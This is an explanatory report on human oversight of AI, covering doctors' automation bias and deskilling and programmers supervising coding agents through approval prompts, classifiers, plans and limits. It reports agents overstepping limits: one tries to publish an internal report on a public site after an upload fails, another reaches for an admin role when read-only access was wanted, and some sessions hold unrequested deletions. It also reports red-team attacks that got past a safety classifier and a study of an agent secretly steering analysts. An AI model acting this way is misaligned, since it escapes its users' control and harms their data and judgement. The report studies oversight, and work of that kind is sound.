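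Large language models can have a similar effect. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a model. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the model's advice on half of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The course did not prevent the harm, and because the trial had no untrained group, we can't tell whether the course reduced it.

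Doctors may be no more easily misled by AI than by other people. In another experiment in the review, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell about equally in both cases, which suggests that a colleague's opinion can also do harm if a doctor hears it before forming their own.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

These experiments tested doctors while they had AI advice. The main evidence on how doctors perform when the advice is removed comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software marks possible polyps on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can develop into cancer.

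Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises Budzyń and colleagues' study of four Polish centres that introduced diagnostic AI software in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the next three months, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

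The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes at the centres could explain the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced the software. Busier doctors may have been more tired or spent less time on each patient. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou considers this an important omission because inspection time can strongly affect detection.

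The patients also differed. The share who were women fell from 62% to 55%, but this can't easily explain the lower detection rate, because men in the study were more likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several such differences and still found lower detection after the introduction of AI. Zhou thinks some differences probably remained. It is also unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to an examination without AI.

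Osmani doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The numbers support this doubt. If 648 of the 1,382 later examinations were done without AI, the other 734 were done with it, or about 39 per doctor. That seems very little AI use to erase a skill built over decades, but it may be enough to change a habit, such as how widely a doctor's eyes move across the screen. Zhou cites an experiment in which people watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes a shorter distance when the software was on.

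The consequences for patients are uncertain too. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are small, and a missed adenoma may take years to cause harm.

Budzyń and colleagues described their study as "hypothesis-generating" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, their reply to letters about it, printed alongside van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). They also raised the possibility that a trial will exaggerate how much AI helps if its doctors alternate between working with and without AI and get worse at working without it.

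### What happened when Norwegian doctors stopped using AI

A prospective study of 5,013 colonoscopies did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. It measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

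| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. They had expected the improvement to last, but the study counts against both lasting learning and lasting loss of skill from using AI.

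A loss of skill is still possible. Among the experienced doctors, a fall to about 23% is within the margin of error, and that would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last period. They had also gained experience by then, which could have hidden some deskilling.

Both studies may be right, because they tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear after doctors stop using the software. Mori co-wrote both studies, so the disagreement is not simply between rival groups.

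Other results are mixed. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors in which those with high detection rates kept improving without AI, while those with low rates did not change significantly. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI later performed better, but the study included only six doctors. On balance, the evidence supports checking for deskilling but not assuming that it has happened.

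### How the MASAI trial divided the work

The strongest evidence in favour of doctors working with AI comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this standard method or to AI-supported screening.

In the AI group, software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read each examination with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each examination with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

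The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with later results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

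| Result | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher with AI. The trial was designed to show that the interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, so it met that aim fairly narrowly.

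Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The trial assigned women to the groups at random, so the two groups probably had similar numbers of cancers to begin with. Standard screening would probably have found many of the extra cancers at a later round. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused illness, and the women who had those were treated unnecessarily. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is somewhat reassuring because screening is meant to find such cancers.

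MASAI tested one AI system at four sites in one country. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two non-randomised studies in which AI-supported reading raised detection by 17% and 18%. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started using the method.

### Why sorting may work better than advice

The supposed AI in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists a verdict, while the software in MASAI mainly directed their attention. A radiologist can check a mark quickly by looking at that part of the image, but checking a complete diagnosis requires much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this difference explains why AI has helped with finding cancers and polyps but has done less for open-ended diagnosis. MASAI didn't test this hypothesis, because every woman in the AI group had both the sorting and the marks.

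Sorting also changes how often a reader sees cancer. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 80 have cancer, with 64 cancers found at screening and 16 appearing later as interval cancers. In *Performance across different versions*, the version of the software that MASAI used gave its top score to 87% of screen-detected cancers and 45% of interval cancers. If a tenth of all examinations receive that score, those 1,000 contain about 63 cancers, or one in 16, compared with one in 125 across all examinations. The research on vigilance found that people notice signals better when they are more frequent, so both readers of this group have an easier job.

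The other 9,000 examinations contain only about 17 cancers, or one in 530. A single radiologist reads each of them, knowing that the software did not rate it as high risk. This is close to the situation in which the British readers missed so many cancers. MASAI's results suggest that the gains elsewhere outweighed any cancers missed in this group, but they do not show that the single readers were good at catching the software's mistakes. A hospital could test this by adding examinations with known cancers that the software had scored low to this group and counting how many the readers detect.

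The hospital could use the time this arrangement saves to let radiologists spend longer on difficult images, or it could employ fewer radiologists. The radiologists in MASAI had learned to read mammograms without AI, so its results do not show whether radiologists who train with AI from the start would do as well.

### When a doctor and AI together do better than either alone

MASAI compared AI-supported radiologists with unsupported ones, but not with AI alone. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* describes a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments across many kinds of work. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

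Two of its examples go in opposite directions.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also tend to know when to trust the AI. People who identified birds well could use its answers selectively, while people who were little better than chance at detecting fake reviews overruled it at the wrong times. Combinations of people and AI also did better when they created something than when they made a decision, though only about a tenth of the papers covered creative work.

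The experiments appeared between January 2020 and July 2023, so the AI systems in them are old, but a later trial of diagnosis with GPT-4 fits the pattern. Sánchez reports that 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on written cases with the model's help and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), however, GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' work in another randomised trial, on tasks where information arrived in stages. If AI systems keep getting better at diagnosis while doctors' ability to judge their advice stays the same, more combinations of doctor and AI will probably score below the AI alone.

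A higher test score for AI isn't enough reason for a hospital to remove the doctor, because in written cases someone has already examined the patient and decided what to record. A system may also work much worse in a hospital than its buyers expect. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. In a study of 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false.

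Doctors who received those alerts could not easily have worked out these figures, because they saw one patient at a time and a missed case produced no alert. Someone had to compare the model's alerts with what happened to thousands of patients. This oversight after the event is a separate job from treating patients, so better bedside training would not have solved the problem.

### Protecting doctors' judgement and skill

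One proposed protection is for doctors to record their own opinion before they see the AI's answer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, that came close to this. Two radiologists read each examination without knowing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. Dembrower and colleagues found that this approach worked better than conventional reading.

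That result supports independent reading as a way to detect cancer, but showing that it also preserves skill would require testing the same radiologists without AI over several years. The method keeps both human readers, so it saves less work than MASAI's. Reading first could also have a drawback in open-ended diagnosis. The researchers who ran the GPT-4 trial suspected that some physicians had kept to their first impression and rejected correct advice, though they did not test this.

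Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of practice without AI, in routine work or simulation. This seems sensible, but doctors in the Polish study did 648 of their 1,382 later examinations (47%) without AI, and the decline appeared in those examinations. If the decline was real, frequent work without AI did not prevent it. The Norwegian doctors, who showed no clear loss, had stopped using AI completely. Longer breaks might therefore work better than alternating days, but neither study compared doctors who had planned breaks with doctors who had none.

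Switching AI off may also be worse for patients. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. Some studies of ordinary practice, including one at Zhou's hospital, have found no such benefit. Where AI does help, it would be fairer for doctors to practise in simulation than to examine some patients without AI.

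Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that making users feel accountable for their decisions can also reduce automation bias. As the Polish job centres suggest, this could backfire if doctors have to answer only for their disagreements with the AI. Another common proposal is to have the software explain its advice, but Sánchez warns that an explanation produced after the fact can increase a doctor's trust without making it easier to tell right advice from wrong.

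Whatever protection a hospital chooses, it has to know whether its doctors' unaided skill is changing. Van de Sande and colleagues propose measuring performance with and without AI separately. Routine records would take too long to show a change in one doctor. Reliably detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% takes roughly 820 examinations before and 820 after. At the Polish doctors' earlier rate of about 42 in three months, each set would take almost five years. A hospital could combine the records of all its doctors, but this might hide one person's decline. Twice a year, it could also show each doctor recorded examinations with known polyps and count how many the doctor notices. This seeded-error test would give an answer much sooner, but it would not measure how thoroughly the doctor moves the camera around the bowel.

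## Programmers and analysts who supervise AI agents

A *coding agent* is an AI system that works through a programming task step by step, reading files, editing them, running commands and using the results to choose its next step. A programmer who supervises one may have to check hundreds of small actions a day, whereas doctors who use diagnostic AI check one patient's images at a time. Most of the agent's actions are harmless, but a bad one can delete a company's database or publish its passwords.

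### How a coding agent asks permission

Anthropic at first left users to check the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Under the default settings described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users had to approve every file change and command. The agent showed each command in a prompt and waited, so the user could take as long as necessary to read it before allowing it or refusing it with one click.

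People who supervise AI agents get frequent approval requests, and nearly all of them are harmless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people who answer many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Many Claude Code users have turned off some or all of the approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written rules by June 2026 that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had at some point switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

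On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action before it runs and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its other Claude apps.

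Anthropic's own staff already used it. In one case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website, which the classifier blocked. In another, the user wanted read-only access to billing records, but the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control.

Anthropic had both commercial and safety reasons for the change. Agents that don't stop for approval can work for hours, and business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes than those who didn't. The company also argued that the classifier was safer than a typical user, and it tested this on more than a thousand people.

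### One dangerous command in each session

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through without reading. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Testing whether users are paying attention requires planting a command they should refuse.

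Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, records whether the screener reports them, and then reveals that the pictures were tests.

For its seeded-error test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work with the agent on a project set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

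Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check behind the classifier. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, which would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

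The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, although the testers who answered 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Fatigue explains only part of the failure. Even early in a session, when the testers were fresh, they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Regular breaks might have kept their detection rate near 17%, which is far too low to rely on.

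### Unable to tell, or reluctant to refuse

The measures used earlier for Ana and Ben, the reviewers of benefit letters, can help to separate poor judgement from reluctance to object. The hit rate, H, is 0.136. The study did not report how often its testers refused harmless commands, so the false alarm rate, F, has to come from somewhere else. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts, which gives

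d' = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78

c = −(−1.10 − 1.88) / 2 = 1.49

On these figures, the testers told dangerous commands from safe ones only slightly better than Ben judged letters (his d' was 0.52), and they were more reluctant to object than Ana (her c was 1.03). Urging them to be stricter would not have helped much. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 65% of the dangerous commands but also refused about 35% of the safe ones, too many for anyone to work with the agent.

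The 3% is only a stand-in for the testers' real false alarm rate, which could have been higher or lower and on which the result depends. The figure comes from other people working on their own projects, who often refused a command because they wanted something different, not because they thought it dangerous.

| Assumed false alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 |
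| 10% | 0.18 | 1.19 |

The testers were strongly inclined to approve under all three assumptions. Their ability to recognise danger could have been anything from moderate to almost nil.

The effect of fatigue is equally uncertain. If the false alarm rate stayed at 3% while the hit rate fell from 17% to 5%, d' dropped from 0.93 to 0.24, so the testers became much worse at telling harmful commands from harmless ones. But if the false alarm rate also fell, from 3% to 0.5%, d' did not change, and the testers had only become less likely to refuse commands. Anthropic could settle this by counting how many harmless commands the testers refused early and late in their sessions.

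Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so a rate of 13.6% could mean that everyone catches about one in seven, or that one person in seven reads carefully and catches nearly all. In the second case, a company could greatly improve its oversight by finding the careful people. Planting several dangerous commands per tester would show which is closer to the truth.

### Why rare dangers are easy to miss

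Reluctance to refuse is to be expected when danger is rare. Psychologists have found that people who search X-ray images for weapons miss a larger share of the weapons when few images contain one, which they call the *prevalence effect*. It resembles the effect of rare signals in vigilance research, but it also occurs when people look at one image at a time and can take as long as they like.

Suppose a programmer answers 10,000 prompts, ten of them for dangerous commands, with the hit and false alarm rates used above. The programmer stops one or two of the dangerous commands and about 300 safe ones, so only one refusal in 220 prevents any harm. Because the other refusals interrupt the work without any benefit, a programmer who learns from this experience will learn to approve commands.

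A classifier can change these odds in the same way that sorting did in the Swedish breast-screening trial. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), an Anthropic engineering post from March, puts the classifier's false alarm rate at about 0.4% in real use. If it blocks 89% of the dangerous commands and 0.4% of the safe ones, then out of 10,000 commands it stops about 9 dangerous ones and 40 safe ones. Nearly one in five of these 49 is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 before, so a person who reviews only the blocked commands has a much easier job to do well. However, that person never sees the one dangerous command that the classifier allowed.

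Planting fake dangers also raises the odds, which is one reason to continue after a study ends. Bainbridge's objection that people stop trusting a system with artificial faults partly applies here, because a programmer who expects tests may mistake a real threat for a test. This mistake does no harm as long as the correct response to both is to refuse.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The study was artificial in ways that probably made people look worse. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and being paid to finish a coding task gave them a reason to keep moving. Programmers protecting their own work might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and Anthropic describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous, so real ones may be harder to spot.

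We also don't know how many testers would have recognised the commands as dangerous if asked. If most would have, the problem was inattention. Otherwise, the testers lacked the ability to spot the danger, and the result is less relevant to experienced engineers.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and its article on the study doesn't include the classifier's false alarm rate. That rate matters because a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands. The 0.4% rate that Anthropic published in March comes from real use, not from the study. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, which also suggests that false alarms are uncommon. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier's d' would be about 3.9. Even if it wrongly blocked 10% of safe commands, its d' would be about 2.5, far above any plausible figure for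 the testers. Its advantage is therefore very unlikely to come only from a greater tendency to block commands.

An outside company, Apollo Research, tried to defeat the classifier with artificial attacks. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These rates are roughly similar to the 11% it missed in the study, although the attacks were different, and Anthropic warns that neither of Apollo's figures is the rate to expect in normal use.

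Anthropic also used an AI model to grade real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

This comparison has realistic stakes, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer projects or more experience. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 0.72 sessions per 1,000 compared with 0.63. Nothing suggests that the flagging was this uneven, but Anthropic did not publish the figures needed to rule it out.

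Each source of evidence is weak in a different way, but all of them favour the classifier. An artificial setting could not easily explain a gap as large as that between 13.6% and 89%. To match the classifier, real programmers would have to be six or seven times as attentive as the testers, which is hard to believe given how widely they use "don't ask again". Anthropic's decision looks right for the approval of single commands.

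People can still be useful reviewers. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to a live system. This need not contradict the study, because a person who reviews three important commands a week is in a different position from one who reviews 50 an hour.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Approving a dangerous command is a mistake no matter who does it. But many decisions people make with an agent have no single right answer, and supervision can fail less obviously there. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, Anthropic, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of such decisions.

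KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes a study in which 50 professional analysts, trained in working out causes from data, worked with Claude Code for about an hour. They had to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it.

Each analyst had to make four choices about method to reach the recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options.

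| Choice | One defensible option | Another |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Adjust for existing differences between farms | Compare changes over time |
| Farms to include | All members of the cooperative | Only farms enrolled in the programme |
| Weighting | By how much each farm produces | Every farm counts equally |

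For each choice and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying anything, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts didn't know that the agent had an assigned preference.

The analysts went with the agent's preference on 86% of the choices about method, compared with the 50% expected by chance. After correcting for chance agreement, they followed it about 72% of the time, compared with about 10% for the recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment. The recruiters and bankers saw only grades, whereas the analysts worked with an agent that gave reasons, answered questions and wrote the code. The trials differed in too many other ways to show which of these features mattered, but they show that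 people's readiness to disagree with a computer in one job is a poor guide to their readiness in another.

When analysts had already taken a side, an agent that favoured the other side also made them 53 percentage points more likely to switch.

The agent's preference had a smaller and less certain direct effect on the final recommendation, raising the share of people who recommended its preferred option by 17 percentage points. If the preference had no effect, a difference that large would appear about 7% of the time (p = 0.069), so the result does not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With only 50 people making one recommendation each, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

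The agent may have influenced the recommendation mainly through the earlier choices. Its assigned preferences on those four choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. But the explanation is plausible, because an analyst may reject the agent's opinion of the programme and still base the decision on numbers that the agent's preferences produced.

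Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their choices correctly, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

People who understate how much they rely on AI are not necessarily being dishonest. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The prices influenced the estate agents as much as they influenced students. The students admitted this, but the estate agents insisted that they had relied on the property and its neighbourhood. As with the recruiters and bankers, people's own accounts are a poor measure of how much they relied on AI.

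### Deference when both answers are defensible

Nobody can say that these analysts made a mistake, because a cooperative short of land has reason to care about yield per hectare, and one short of money has reason to care about yield per unit of cost. Hit rates and false alarm rates can only be calculated when there is a right answer. Most research on overreliance also depends on having one, because it counts how often people accept bad advice or reject good advice. The coin flip instead lets researchers measure how much people's choices change when only the agent's preference changes.

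Analysts mostly accepted the agent's honest case for whichever option the coin flip selected, so their choice usually depended on which argument they happened to hear. Taking good advice is arguably part of good judgement, and a sensible person can find an honest case convincing. But an expert should be harder to sway, or should at least notice that the other option has a case as well.

Deference also matters because so many people use the same few agents. If 100 analysts evaluated 100 cooperatives and divided evenly on how to measure success, a reader comparing their reports would see the disagreement. If the same agent advised all of them and favoured yield per hectare, about 86 would use that measure. The reader would see near-consensus, and the reports would seldom mention that it came from the agent's advice.

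Experts who work without AI are also biased. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) discusses a project in which many research teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The researchers' own beliefs were a major source of the differences between their results. When the two coding agents tested in the paper were instructed to hold an anti-immigration belief, their average results did not detectably change. Using an agent may therefore keep an analyst's politics from affecting the results. But different analysts at least have different politics, and in the 50-analyst trial, the agent's hidden instructions strongly influenced the results.

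The trial used only one invented task, and no farmer's income depended on the answer. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. An ordinary agent may also have weaker preferences than the one in the trial, or argue for them less persistently. Anthropic ran this study too, but the result is awkward for a company that sells such agents, so bias in its favour is less of a concern than with auto mode.

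Turner suggests telling the agent to point out each such choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. This takes little effort and addresses the main weakness, which is that the analysts heard a case for only one side. Before signing an analysis, Turner also wants to know how the alternatives would change the conclusion. An agent can quickly rerun the numbers for all 16 combinations of the four choices. If 15 favour the programme, the agent's preferences hardly matter, but if only half do, the cooperative should know that its answer depends on what it values.

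### More output than anyone can read

Checking an agent's work also takes time, and agents produce far more than people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company worked six hours in interactive sessions for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

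*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the study's figures for each group, based on an assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent ten hours a week reading the agents' output would cover about 2.4% of it. If the agents made five harmful mistakes in different places that week, an engineer reading at random for those ten hours would have about an 11% chance of seeing at least one.

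These figures are rough. Much of the output consists of intermediate steps that nobody needs to read, but 250 words a minute is a reading speed for ordinary prose, and checking code or a contract takes much longer. The exact time engineers need for review is uncertain, but it is more than they have.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at the company waiting for a person. This gives employees a strong reason to answer quickly. As with Waymo's remote assistants, several requests can arrive at once, and it is hard to tell which matters most. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger.

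Employees responded by supervising less directly, for example by using agents to sort other agents' requests or review their work. The share of interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Using agents this way reduces how much employees have to read, but somebody then has to know whether the reviewing agent reviews well.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and found that most still checked AI's work closely. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. They preferred to hand over tasks whose results were easy to check. That is a sensible rule, but it becomes harder to follow as agents take on longer and more complicated tasks.

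### Approving plans, setting limits and reviewing results

If people can't read everything or reliably approve each step, they have to choose what to check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that nobody can approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is.

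Suppose Farah, who runs an online shop, asks an agent to merge duplicate customer accounts. The job takes 300 commands. She could approve each command, approve a plan at the start, limit what the agent may do, or look at the result.

| What Farah checks | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each command | She can stop a single harmful step | Nearly all of the 300 prompts are harmless |
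| The plan | She makes a few decisions about things she understands | The agent may depart from the plan |
| The limits | They work even when she isn't paying attention | She has to foresee the danger |
| The result | She sees related changes together | Some harm may already be permanent |

Under the plan, the agent will merge accounts that have the same postal address. Farah rejects the plan because she knows that many of her customers share addresses in student housing. She would probably have approved the same mistake if it had appeared as a line of database code in the 140th prompt of the afternoon.

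People seem to engage more with plans than with permission requests. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. This shows that users read the plans, while there is less evidence that they read permission requests. The difference in rates doesn't measure how much better they catch errors in plans, because a plan leaves much more room for disagreement, and many users probably reject one after thinking of something better. Nobody seems to have published a test that plants a dangerous step in a plan and counts how many users notice it.

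A good plan can also give false confidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Mitchell et al., 2026), an interview study of developers who use coding agents, reports that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These assumptions are often right and save a great deal of time, but they fail when the agent meets an obstacle halfway through and improvises, as it did when the upload to Anthropic's internal drive failed.

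Limits on what an agent can do don't require anyone to watch it work. Farah could give the agent a copy of the database and no access to email, so a mistake would at worst waste an afternoon. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that for agents this kind of oversight has to come first. They argue that approving each action defeats the purpose of having an agent, and that reviewing general patterns afterwards is too coarse to prevent harm that builds up gradually.

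Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's letters and appointments, dozens of items an hour. The leader sets out in advance the rules and values the agent should follow and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards she inspects what it did and improves the instructions. They compare this to a manager who sets goals and constraints for an employee and judges the results later. But a manager can ask whether an employee understands why something matters, and the employee has usually learned much about the organisation that nobody wrote down. With an agent, the leader has to make all of this explicit.

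The proposal's weak point is that the leader's instructions may be incomplete. The leader may forbid the agent to share unpublished results but not think to forbid a polite reply that reveals when a paper will appear. Baum and colleagues recognise this, and also that the agent may misread or break the instructions and that the inspection may miss these failures. Their argument is philosophical and includes no measurements. Limits on access, such as having the agent work on a copy, are much more dependable than written values because they work even if the agent misunderstands its instructions.

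Reviewing the result works best in combination with such limits. Because the edits are in a copy of the database, Farah can look for mistakes before they affect her customers. She could check 50 merged accounts at random before replacing the real database with the copy. If 5% of the merges are wrong, she has a 92% chance of finding at least one. If 0.5% are wrong, her chance is only 22%, so this check is likely to catch common mistakes but miss rare ones.

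Most of the benefit comes from making actions reversible, because Farah can then check the work when she has time. Prompts during the work still make sense for the few steps that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to every customer. If she sees three prompts a day instead of 300, she has a fair chance of reading them.

The Singapore Consensus also suggests relaxing these requirements and giving an agent more autonomy as it proves reliable. This is reasonable, but it depends on how well reviewers detect harmful actions. If they notice only 13.6% of them, the agent's recorded rate of harmful actions will be about one-seventh of the true rate, and an organisation that relies on that record will relax its checks too soon.

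### Looking after the people who check

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should give the needs of the people who oversee agents as much weight as the agents' abilities. Their central claim is that overseeing an agent wears down the attention and skill the job requires. They support this with earlier research on automation, including Bainbridge's, and list many remedies, but they don't test them on people who supervise agents.

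Several of the remedies make users think before they approve. A user could record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a short question such as what evidence would change their mind. The trial of 50 analysts suggests that recording a decision first would not prevent deference on its own, because many analysts switched even after taking a side. But it would leave a record of the switch, which the cooperative could ask the analyst to explain. Mitchell and colleagues admit that users may dislike such interruptions, and the history of Claude Code's prompts suggests that users may then approve without paying attention.

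Other remedies reduce the number of decisions the supervisor has to make. The agent can finish a logical piece of work and present all its changes together, while automated checks cover whatever needs no judgement. Auto mode also automates some of the judgement, since its classifier has to assess whether an action fits what the user wanted.

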